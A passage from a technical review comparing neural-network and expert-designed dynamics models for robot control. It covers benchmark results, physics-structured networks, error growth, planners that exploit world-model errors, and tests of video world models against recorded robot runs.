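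When scored at its best amplitude in each run, the network came within about two points of the Box-Jenkins model at both noise levels. Its main weakness was therefore uneven performance across amplitudes, which matters for control because a controller seldom keeps to one amplitude.

Networks with more layers fitted worse. At 5 percent noise and amplitude 1, networks with one layer of one to six units all had a fit of about 90 percent, compared with 82 percent for two layers of four units and 44 percent for three layers. At amplitude 5, the three-layer network's fit was −282 percent, far worse than a flat-line prediction.

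The last test used a Hammerstein system, in which the input passes through a fixed curve, $10u^3 + 3.5u^2 + u$, and then through the same linear plant. Training inputs ranged from −2 to 2, with 1 percent noise. A polynomial Hammerstein model had a fit of about 95 percent at input amplitudes of −2.5 and 2.5, outside the training range, because a cubic keeps the right shape there. A network with three layers of three units had fits of −1 and 15 percent at the same amplitudes. It also failed at some amplitudes inside the range, with a fit of 89 percent at −1.5 but −4 percent at 1.5. The polynomial model also fitted poorly where the plant's response was small, with a fit of only 53 percent at −0.5.

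Zhou and Zhu greatly favored the expert by setting the Box-Jenkins and Hammerstein models to the correct structure and order, which an engineer with a real machine has to guess. They trained the networks only on one-step error and report no penalty on large weights, a common way to limit a network's flexibility. The networks were also small, but this is a weak objection because the linear part alone could represent the first plant and adding units did not help. They simulated only cascade networks, so their criticism of LSTMs is based on parameter counts and on tests by others.

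A method that cannot model a linear plant will not necessarily do worse on a nonlinear one, although Zhou and Zhu argue that it will. A network's ability to represent nonlinear functions can only cause errors on a linear plant, but a model without that ability may be unable to fit data from a nonlinear plant at all.

### The same network on a nonlinear circuit

Zhou and Zhu took the cascade network from *Deep Learning and System Identification* (2020), in which Ljung, Andersson and colleagues tested it on the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that mimics a weight on a stiffening spring. Ljung and colleagues fitted models to about 8,000 samples and simulated them on a different kind of signal, without access to the measured output. A linear Box-Jenkins model reproduced 29.7 percent of the output's variation. A cascade network with six layers of six units reproduced 99.2 percent, and the error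 was barely visible on a plot. An LSTM with eight units reproduced 88.9 percent. It did worst where the input exceeded the training amplitude, because its units saturate and cannot follow a larger signal.

Ljung and colleagues also give a reason depth can help. In a network with $L$ layers of $d$ units, the number of weights grows roughly as $Ld^2$, but the number of bends in the fitted curve can grow as $d^L$. A deep network can therefore be very flexible for its number of weights, although randomly generated networks had far fewer bends than the maximum.

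The expert's model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was linear and could not represent a spring that stiffens. An engineer who knew about the spring would have added a cubic term. Ljung and colleagues report a fairer comparison, in which the cascade network matched the best results from other sophisticated methods.

### Results on public benchmarks

The Silverbox is now one of several public benchmarks with fixed training and test records, which allow comparisons between papers. Roschkowski and Gernandt (2026), in *DS3M*, tested a new neural model on four of them. It improves on SUBNET, an earlier neural method that estimates a hidden state from recent measurements. Both methods train on simulation error over stretches of data, which avoids a weakness of Zhou and Zhu's networks. On the Silverbox's three test records, the typical errors in millivolts were:

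| Model | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with nonlinear feedback | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1–60 seconds |
| SUBNET | 0.36 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 1–4 days |
| DS3M | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.5 hours |

The new model had the lowest error on two records, but on the record that goes furthest beyond the training data, its error was more than twice that of the structured model. Like the Silverbox itself, the structured model is a linear system with a static nonlinear function in a feedback loop. Training on simulation error thus did not remove the networks' difficulty with extrapolation, and Roschkowski and Gernandt say the same of SUBNET-type methods in general.

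A structured model may contain a neural network. *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) fits the same kind of feedback model to the Silverbox benchmark and uses a network of only 15 units to prepare the fit. This preparation took 21 seconds on average.

On the other three benchmarks, the new neural model matched or beat the alternatives that Roschkowski and Gernandt list. On the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit, which passes a signal through a linear filter, a saturating component and a second linear filter, its error was 0.24 millivolts, compared with 0.42 for a polynomial model. On a motor-driven positioning system, its error was 1.8 millimetres, compared with 2.6 for the best alternative. On a circuit with several parallel filter chains, the neural model matched a structured feedback model on one test record and beat it on four.

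Whether a neural network beats the polynomial model on the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit depends on the network and its training. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent networks on this circuit in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, and their best network had an error of 3.50 millivolts. The two reference networks they took from Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, had errors of 3.97 and 4.45 millivolts. All three errors are more than eight times the polynomial model's and more than fourteen times that of Roschkowski and Gernandt's neural model.

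### A small drone

Flight is closer to the machines for which engineers want learned models. Busetto, Cereda and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark*, published 75,000 samples from a quadrotor that weighs less than 50 grams and is unstable without feedback. De Carli and colleagues trained their network on nine of these flights and tested it on three flights of a different kind. They compared it with several reference models, including one derived from physics. The mean errors after one step, or 0.01 seconds, and after 50 steps, or half a second, were:

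| Quantity | Physics, 1 step | Network, 1 step | Physics, 50 steps | Network, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 0.0013 | 0.0078 | 0.127 | 0.188 |
| Velocity (m/s) | 0.0080 | 0.0224 | 0.578 | 0.483 |
| Attitude (rad) | 0.0011 | 0.0053 | 0.254 | 0.165 |
| Angular velocity (rad/s) | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.884 | 0.818 |

The physics model predicted all four quantities more accurately after one step, but the network predicted three of them more accurately after half a second. For attitude, the direction the drone points, the physics model's error was a fifth of the network's after one step but about 1.5 times the network's after half a second. A one-step test can therefore give false confidence in an expert-designed model as well as in a network.

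A planner uses every step up to its horizon, so the models can't be ranked by their final-step error alone. When De Carli and colleagues added up the errors over the whole half second, the physics model was more accurate than the network on position, velocity and angular velocity, and less accurate only on attitude. A hybrid of physics and learning was slightly more accurate than the physics model on velocity and angular velocity. The researchers attribute the large gap in position mainly to the physics model calculating position from velocity, a relation that their network had to learn from data.

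### Networks with built-in physics

One way to combine the two approaches is to structure the network so that it satisfies a physical law for any values of its weights. Sivaranjani and colleagues distinguish this from adding a penalty for violations during training, which doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the law.

Lutter and Peters (2021), in *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models*, describe Lagrangian networks for machines made of rigid links. The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

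$$\mathcal{L}(q,\dot q) = \tfrac12\,\dot q^{\top} M(q)\,\dot q - V(q),$$

where $q$ lists the joint angles, $M$ is the mass matrix, which describes how hard the joints are to accelerate, and $V$ is the potential energy. For the pendulum, $M = ml^2$ and $V = -mgl\cos\theta$. One network supplies $M$ and another supplies $V$. The program then obtains the accelerations from a standard equation of mechanics,

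$$M(q)\,\ddot q = \tau - \nabla_q V(q) - \dot M\,\dot q + \tfrac12\,\nabla_q\big(\dot q^{\top} M(q)\,\dot q\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the torque at the joints, $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes during the motion, and $\nabla_q$ is the gradient with respect to the joint angles. For the pendulum this gives back the equation of motion without friction.

The first network outputs a triangular matrix $A$ with a positive diagonal, and the program sets the mass matrix to $M = AA^{\top} + \epsilon I$ for a small positive $\epsilon$. Every motion then has positive kinetic energy, so the model cannot contain a negative mass, which ordinary regression can produce. By construction, total energy also changes only at the rate $\dot q^{\top}\tau$, the power that the torques supply, whereas an ordinary network can predict that a free-swinging pendulum gains energy.

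Hamiltonian networks give the same guarantees but represent the state with position and momentum. Engineers can rarely use them directly on robots because robot sensors do not measure momentum.

A model that conserves energy can still make inaccurate or even unbounded predictions. Lutter and Peters point out that outside the training data the learned potential energy is essentially random. The predicted motion can then accelerate without limit, gaining kinetic energy as the learned potential energy falls. A common method of solving the equations in discrete time steps can also add or remove a little energy.

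Real joints lose energy to friction, so a Lagrangian network needs an extra term for it. One option is a standard friction formula, which assumes that the friction in a joint depends only on that joint's speed. The other is another neural network, which can learn to predict the whole motion by itself, so that the energy networks contribute nothing. Programmers try to prevent this by penalising the size of the extra term.

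Contact is harder to model because this requires knowing where two bodies touch and in which direction they push each other. The methods that Lutter and Peters review handle only special cases such as bouncing balls and discs. One method needs the exact shapes of the bodies, and an engineer who has those can often write the equations of motion directly.

Dissipative networks, also called port-Hamiltonian networks, include energy loss from the start:

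$$\dot x = \big(J(x) - R(x)\big)\nabla E(x) + G(x)\,u .$$

Here $E$ is the stored energy and $G$ determines how the input acts. The matrix $J$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $J^{\top} = -J$, so it moves energy between parts of the system without changing the total. The matrix $R$ is positive semidefinite and can only remove energy. Networks can supply all four, with $J = S - S^{\top}$ and $R = BB^{\top}$ for any matrices $S$ and $B$. It follows that

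$$\dot E = -\nabla E^{\top} R\,\nabla E + \nabla E^{\top} G\,u \;\le\; \nabla E^{\top} G\,u ,$$

so the stored energy never grows faster than the input supplies it. This property is called passivity. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, caution that it does not guarantee that the model comes to rest in the right place. A passive model of the pendulum could settle at 20 degrees, for example, unless training or a further constraint puts the resting point at the bottom.

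The guarantee also concerns whatever function the model uses as its energy. Roschkowski and Gernandt built a dissipative version of their model for the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit and defined each component's energy as half the squared length of its hidden state. This prevents the hidden state from growing without limit when the component's input is zero, but nothing connects the defined energy to the energy in the circuit. The dissipative version had an error of 0.28 millivolts after fewer training steps, compared with 0.24 millivolts for the unrestricted model.

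### Comparing all three on physical machines

Lutter and Peters compared Lagrangian networks with system identification and with ordinary networks. On a simulated two-link arm, they measured how long each model's prediction stayed within about 5 degrees of the true motion. With 100,000 samples spread evenly over the states, the Lagrangian network's predictions stayed within that limit for 5.6 seconds on average, and an ordinary network's for 2.5 seconds. With 2,500 samples from an arm that drew letters, the times were 2.3 and 1.8 seconds. The Lagrangian network's built-in assumptions were correct in this simulation, so these gains are roughly the most that such assumptions can provide.

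Lutter and Peters then used the models to control a Barrett arm with four moving joints. For each movement, the controller applied the torque the model predicted, plus a correction for the remaining error. They trained the models at one speed and tested them at higher speeds.

In simulation, the ordinary network tracked best at the training speed but lost accuracy fastest as the speed rose. The Lagrangian network lost less accuracy, and the identified model lost the least because the masses it estimates are the same at every speed. On the real arm, the ordinary network was again the most accurate at the training speed, followed by the Lagrangian network. The identified model and a model with the manufacturer's constants were less accurate at that speed but lost less accuracy at higher speeds. Unlike in simulation, the Lagrangian network lost more accuracy at higher speeds than the ordinary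 network did. Cables drive the arm's joints and the sensors are at the motors, so slack in a cable goes unmeasured and the arm does not behave as a set of rigid links. This made the Lagrangian network's built-in physics slightly wrong, and the network could not learn to correct the error.

System identification failed on a different machine, a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm. The task was to swing it upright with a controller that compares its energy with the energy it needs at the top. The controller succeeded with the manufacturer's constants and with the Lagrangian network, but not with the identified model, even though that model used the correct equations. The pendulum is so small and light that measurement noise greatly affected the estimated constants. The estimated masses were too low, so the controller pushed too weakly. The controller could not use the ordinary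 network, which does not calculate energy.

### How far the rankings carry over

The Barrett arm shows why a general ranking of learned and expert-designed models is unlikely. The identified model assumes rigid links, which reduces its accuracy at the training speed, where the network can learn the effect of the cables from data, but helps at higher speeds, where the network has no data. Someone choosing a model for another robot would need to know how nearly rigid it is and how far its use will depart from the training runs, and a benchmark on a different machine doesn't provide this information. Choosing a structure for the Silverbox is easy because the circuit's design is public.

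Most of these comparisons also measure only prediction error. Lutter and Peters tested the models in controllers because earlier studies had found that average prediction error is a poor guide to control performance and often makes it look better than it is. Averages also hide the rare large errors that matter most for safety.

The lesson about validation depends less on the plant. Zhou and Zhu's network could represent the plant exactly and had unlimited noise-free data, yet its one-step error did not predict how it would behave at a fifth of the training amplitude. Any engineer can run the test that exposed this problem by simulating the model over the full planning horizon with inputs that differ from the training inputs in size and kind. A model that fails is unsafe to use with those inputs, whatever its structure, but a pass applies only to the inputs tested.

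## Experiments on planners that search inside a learned model

Zhou and Zhu chose the inputs on which they tested their network, but in use a planner chooses them, and its search favours inputs whose results the model overestimates. The harm depends on how quickly errors grow along a plan and how extensively the planner searches. Researchers have measured both, mostly in simulation.

### Error growth on stable and unstable machines

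Whether a prediction error grows or dies out depends largely on the machine's poles. For a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, the poles are the eigenvalues of $A$. At each step, the system multiplies deviations along certain directions by these factors. If every pole has a magnitude below 1, every deviation eventually dies out and the system is stable.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, simulated a system with three state variables and varied its three poles, which all had the same value $\rho$. Random numbers between −1 and 1 set how the variables affected one another. They trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error soon leveled off. Accuracy worsened quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and beyond 1 the errors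 grew too fast to plot. More random noise raised the errors without making them grow faster.

The compounding bound predicts this pattern, but the experiment gives little evidence about how well networks learn. Lambert and colleagues drew a new $B$ for every run, so no network could learn what the inputs do. Removing the inputs cut the errors about a hundredfold but left the curves with a similar shape. A steady error can also be large. On this system, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the networks. In most of the simulated tasks where the error levelled off, the predictions were already useless for control by then.

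A hovering drone is on the boundary of stability. Nothing pushes it back to level or to its old position, so in the simplest model its poles are exactly 1. A constant error in the predicted angular acceleration therefore makes the tilt error grow with the square of time. The tilt error causes an error in the predicted sideways acceleration, so the position error grows with the fourth power of time, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a network trained on 0.1-second stretches of simulated flight had average errors of 6 centimetres in position and about 6 degrees in orientation after half a second. Lambert and colleagues also tested networks on recordings from a real 27-gram drone, and found that networks trained on data with a lower control frequency predicted more accurately, even though each step covered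 more time.

A standing human-sized robot behaves like the upright pendulum, with a pole above 1, so a small error in its predicted position doubles roughly every 0.2 seconds. *Koopman DCM* (2026) describes a method that learns this rate of falling from data. When trained only on one-step error, the method tended to underestimate the rate on data from a real robot. Adding errors over several steps to the training reduced the problem. A controller that uses too low a rate would overestimate how much time it has to recover.

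How quickly prediction errors grow also depends on the model's design. *STRIDE* (2026) compares predictions for a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid over 30 steps. An ordinary network's error grew almost exponentially, while that of a Lagrangian network, which has the laws of mechanics built in, grew roughly linearly. *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) reports a similar contrast, in which a simplified physics-based model that covers only the centre of mass did reasonably well at first but poorly beyond ten steps. A long prediction can also miss an event entirely. The quadruped model in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) does not predict when a collision ends a run, which is one reason the study uses only short predictions.

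### How a sampling planner works

The cross-entropy method is a common way to search for a plan inside a learned model. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it with LeWM, a latent model of camera images. An encoder turns the present image into a list of numbers $z_1$ and an image of the goal into $z_g$. In a typical set-up, the planner then works as follows:

1. It draws 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
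2. The model predicts the final state $\hat z_H$ that each sequence leads to.
3. The planner gives each sequence the cost $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, its predicted distance from the goal.
4. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and moves the distribution to their mean and spread.
5. It repeats these steps 30 times and returns the final mean as the plan.

The planner never learns whether a low cost is correct. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

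$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $c_{\text{real}}$ is the cost of the real outcome and $\epsilon$ is the effect of the model's prediction error. A plan can score well because its real cost is low or because its error is negative. Suppose that $N$ plans are equally good in reality and that their errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The plan with the lowest predicted cost then looks better than it is by up to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is $3.4\sigma$ for 300 plans and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. If all 300 plans end 10 centimetres from the goal and the typical error is 2 centimetres, the planner will pick one that the model places 3 or 4 centimetres away. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

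The formula assumes a fixed set of plans, but the cross-entropy method draws each new set around the plans that scored best in the previous one. The search can therefore drift into a region where the model consistently overestimates how well plans will perform. The real differences between candidates also shrink as the search narrows, so prediction error has more influence on which plan is chosen.

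### Plans that get worse as the search continues

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect by running a planner's current plan in the simulator after every iteration. Its main example is Wall, a task in which an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The model was DINO-WM, which predicts image features from an existing vision network. Over 148 problems, the plan's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In a typical failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

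The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since the plan keeps changing. However, in all 61 cases on Wall where Tian and colleagues could compare the working plan with the failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. They also ran 50 candidates from single iterations to measure how much of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the real outcome. The share fell from 85 percent at iteration 10 to 44 percent at iteration 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

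Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, spanning three models and two planners, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The other planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages the sampled plans and gives more weight to the better ones. In the remaining six combinations, this failure rate was at most 8 percent, and in two of them it was zero.

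Nothing in the model's predictions reliably distinguished failing plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues scored each detection method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of several novelty detectors scored 0.63. These detectors flag predictions that differ from the training data. But the planner had searched for plans whose predicted end looks like the goal, and a realistic goal image resembles the training data whether or not the plan works.

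To keep the planner to familiar actions, Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range in the training data. This reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. On Cube the share stayed at 16 percent, because the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted incorrectly.

### When the planner misses a good plan

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguished this from model error by having the model predict the cost of a plan known to work. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried, the planner would have chosen the working plan had it tried it, so the search is at fault. Otherwise, the model is at fault because it ranks a failing plan at least as high as a working one.

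On PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM, another latent model. This fits the results of Tian and colleagues, whose planners lost at most 8 percent of solved problems on PushT. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model caused all 67 failures with DINO-WM. It assigned a cost of 0.58 to the known solutions and 0.32 to the planner's failing choices, although the real cost of a known solution was zero.

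The cost function worked well on the images that the arm really produced, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94 on the same scale as above, but on predicted images it scored 0.54. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related result for a learned cost that estimates how many video frames separate two images. With one model, the cost's average error was 10.4 frames on real images and 18.0 on predicted ones. With a second model, whose one-step error was less than a third as large, the cost's average error was 12.5 frames on real images and 12.9 on predicted ones.

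More search helped on PushT but not reliably on Metaworld. Making the search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered DINO-WM's predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The two studies can both be right about Wall, although they seem to disagree. Jia and colleagues attributed 19 of 25 failures there to the search. A direct path through the door may have a lower predicted cost than any plan the planner tried, even if the planner also replaces a rough plan that works with a failing one that the model overrates. Classifying a failure as a search failure therefore does not show that the model ranks the other plans correctly.

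For each Metaworld task, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 segments of recorded demonstrations whose start and end best matched the robot's current position and its goal. Averaging the actions in these segments solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when using the model to choose one of the segments. The averaging method depends on knowing where the robot's hand should finish, and it solved only 13 tasks without that information.

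### Sources of the exploited errors

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both relationships, and its validation error looked normal. The planner then chose actions that were too large, because the model predicted they would move the agent only half as far as they actually did. Retraining on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 percent and raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.82.

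The study's most striking result therefore comes largely from one fixable error and is weak evidence about latent models in general. It still matters for safety because the faulty model had passed ordinary validation, and a planner found the fault within a few iterations.

Engineers often store a trained network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on a small computer, and this can also introduce errors. Jia and colleagues did this to the PushT models and left the tasks and the planner unchanged. With DINO-WM, the share of failures caused by the model's ranking rose from 22 percent at full precision to 80 percent at 6 bits. A planner that started its search from demonstrations solved 86 of 96 problems at full precision, 57 at 6 bits and 6 at 4 bits. JEPA-WM lost no performance at 5 bits. Test results for the full-precision model therefore may not hold for a compressed copy.

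Errors can also come from the sensors. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* that small disturbances to a world model's input can cause errors in the model and in the planners that use it.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues reduced the losses without retraining the world model. Their round-trip check uses a small second network, trained on real pairs of images, to estimate the action between two consecutive states. During planning, the network estimates actions from the predicted states, and the planner compares these estimates with the planned actions. The planner penalizes plans that need large actions to produce a small predicted movement.

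The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state. A step left and then a step right, for example, ends in the same place as a step right and then a step left. The second network $g$ therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions, $s(a_t)$. For a plan of $H$ such blocks, the penalty is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2 ,$$

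and the planner minimises the predicted cost plus a multiple of $r$. The penalty doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to be larger for bad plans than for good ones by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

The table gives the final plan's success rate with and without the check, and the share of solved problems that the final plan lost without the check. CEM is the cross-entropy method.

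| Model and task | Planner | Success with check | Success without check | Solved, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.55 | 0.24 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.76 | 0.39 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 0.41 | 0.37 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.94 | 0.56 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 0.72 | 0.62 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 0.79 | 0.64 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.75 | 0.71 | 14% |
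| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 0.81 | 0.82 | 8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 0.81 | 0.77 | 7% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.52 | 0.67 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% |

The check raised the success rate in all seven combinations with large losses. Where losses were small, it did not raise the rate significantly and often lowered it, so an engineer should measure the losses before adding the check. The gain was also small on Reacher, a two-jointed arm driven by torques. The effects of these torques do not simply add up over five actions.

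On Wall, the check performed almost as well as correcting the faulty data, and better than stopping the search at its best iteration or penalising disagreement within an ensemble of models. But the check is also a learned network, and a longer search may find its errors. When the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, the success rate with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall but hardly changed on Cube and TwoRoom.

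### Short horizons and replanning

The success rates above are for plans that the simulator ran from start to finish without a new measurement. Most controllers replan, and replanning recovers from many failures. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. A second plan then raised the success rate from 0.54 to 0.88, and the round-trip check added almost nothing. But on Cube, where the planner also had a second attempt, the check raised the rate from 0.70 to 0.81.

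Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little model exploitation in a controller that replans at every step. They compared predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upright, and found small differences across ten test episodes for each of three training runs. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short prediction horizon and the replanning were responsible, but caution that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

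Their controller also searches very little. It starts from five plans proposed by a trained policy and improves each once, which takes 75 model predictions per decision, whereas the planner on Wall used 45,000 for one plan. A search that stays close to a trained policy has little opportunity to find unusual errors in the model. In further tests, longer horizons and more rounds of improvement lowered performance on some tasks, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that model error was the cause.

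Planning over a short horizon is consistent with the safe-horizon theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, but it limits what the planner can do. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that models predicting five steps could guide a robot reliably for only five to ten control steps, while the tasks took 16 to 53. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend this range. A short horizon can also be dangerous. The arm moving towards a barrier at 2 radians per second needs half a second to stop even if its brakes work as the model predicts, so a planner that looks only 0.3 seconds ahead would start braking too late.

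### Missed goals and accidents

Simulation let the researchers isolate the mechanism. Tian and colleagues could return the agent to exactly the same start and run the plan from each of 30 iterations, and Jia and colleagues ran more than 100,000 candidate plans on PushT alone. Neither would be practical on a physical robot. The experiments show that planners select overrated plans and how often they did so under the test conditions.

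Those frequencies can't be read as accident rates. They change with the number of iterations, the quality of the labels and the precision of the weights, all of which an engineer can choose or correct. A failure in these tests is also only a missed goal, such as an agent stopping on the wrong side of a wall or a block ending up at the wrong angle, and the next plan can start from there. Estimating how often a deployed robot would injure someone requires two rates that these benchmarks don't measure: how often the robot meets situations that its model misjudges, and how often the resulting plan leads to harmful contact before replanning or a safety system stops it.

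### Repairing a model with preferences

Another response to exploitation is to correct the model where it is wrong. Collecting more recordings would help, but it can be slow or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two predicted movements is more realistic. They have to judge realism rather than task success, because someone judging success at a maze might prefer a shortcut through a wall, and training on that answer would make the error worse.

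If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a movement $\sigma$, the method treats the chance that a person prefers $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ as

$$P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma) - \ell(\sigma'))}} .$$

Training adjusts the weights so that this formula matches the answers, which makes realistic movements more probable under the model and unrealistic ones less probable. Each answer carries little information: when learning a simple simulated world from scratch, the method needed about a million answers to match training on 1,000 recorded movements. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore start from a trained model and ask mostly about situations where several copies of it make different predictions.

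On mazes of four sizes, answers to 1,600 targeted questions raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 84–88 percent to 94–97 percent. With the same number of questions about randomly chosen situations, the share rose to 90–93 percent. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted questions improved the trained model, but random ones made it less accurate.

A program that knew the true rules gave all the answers, so the results don't include human mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and the model's uncertainty, but didn't test whether a planner still exploited the repaired model. A planner could search for the 3 to 6 percent of moves that the model still predicted wrongly. The method is intended for obvious errors, such as an object passing through a wall. A person watching a predicted video of the motorised arm would probably not notice it braking a third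 harder than the real arm can.

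## Tests of video world models against recorded robot runs

Comparing a predicted video with a recording of a real robot is a stricter check than having a person judge whether the video looks realistic. The tester gives the model the recording's first camera image and the commands the robot then executed, and compares the video the model predicts with the rest of the recording. Both videos start from the same scene and follow the same commands, so apart from chance effects, any difference between them is a prediction error. The model sees no further real images and must continue from its own predictions, so the test measures simulation error rather than one-step error.

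These errors matter for safety when engineers use a model in place of the robot to train or approve a controller. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for world models, points out that such uses assume actions have the same outcomes in the model as in reality, and that developers rarely test this directly. A wrong prediction can make a bad controller look good, as with the arm whose model overestimates its brakes. For example, a video model might predict a successful grasp when the gripper closes two centimetres short of a cup. Any controller that misses in this way benefits from the error, even if no planner searches for it.

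### Missed grasps that look successful

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to seven video models, using 335 recorded runs. The runs come from two types of two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, and from human hands. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening and closing drawers. Most runs last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40 percent of which fail. In one failed attempt, the gripper misses a piece of fruit and closes on nothing, but the predicted video shows a successful grasp.

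A language model scores outcomes by writing statements that are true of the real image at the end of each attempt, such as "The banana is on the table," and checking whether the predicted image satisfies them. A second score measures how far the arm and the handled object are from their positions in the real image. Displacements of up to 30 pixels get full marks and those of 150 pixels or more get none, with deductions when the match between the images is uncertain. A third score compares the appearance of the arm and object.

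All the models placed the arm more accurately than the object. Over the first 30 seconds on the G2, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 on the arm's position but 45.4 on the object's, and IRASim, a smaller model, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The commands largely determine the arm's path, and an engineer can calculate that path from the arm's geometry without a neural network. The object's path, for which engineers most want a learned model, depends on where the fingers touch the object, how hard they press and whether it slips.

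Accuracy also fell over longer runs. The table gives results for the five models tested on the G2 with human operators. The overall score is the average of the three scores described above.

| Model | Outcomes, first 30 s | Outcomes, full run | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
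| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 had the second-highest overall score after 30 seconds but the lowest over the full run, so a short test would have ranked it too high. GE-Sim 2.0's score declined least. Its developers had pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, an earlier robot similar to the G2, but this can't fully explain the result, because DreamDojo also started from a version trained on AgiBot robots and lost almost half its score. GE-Sim 2.0 also draws the commanded hand positions into each camera image, which may help it follow the commands. Duan and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

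On the YAM robot, GE-Sim 2.0 led the next-best model by 6.8 points in the first 30 seconds, down from 19.9. Its overall score fell by 14.6 points over the full run, compared with 11.3 for IRASim, and two other models predicted the outcomes of full runs more accurately. So a model's accuracy on one robot is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

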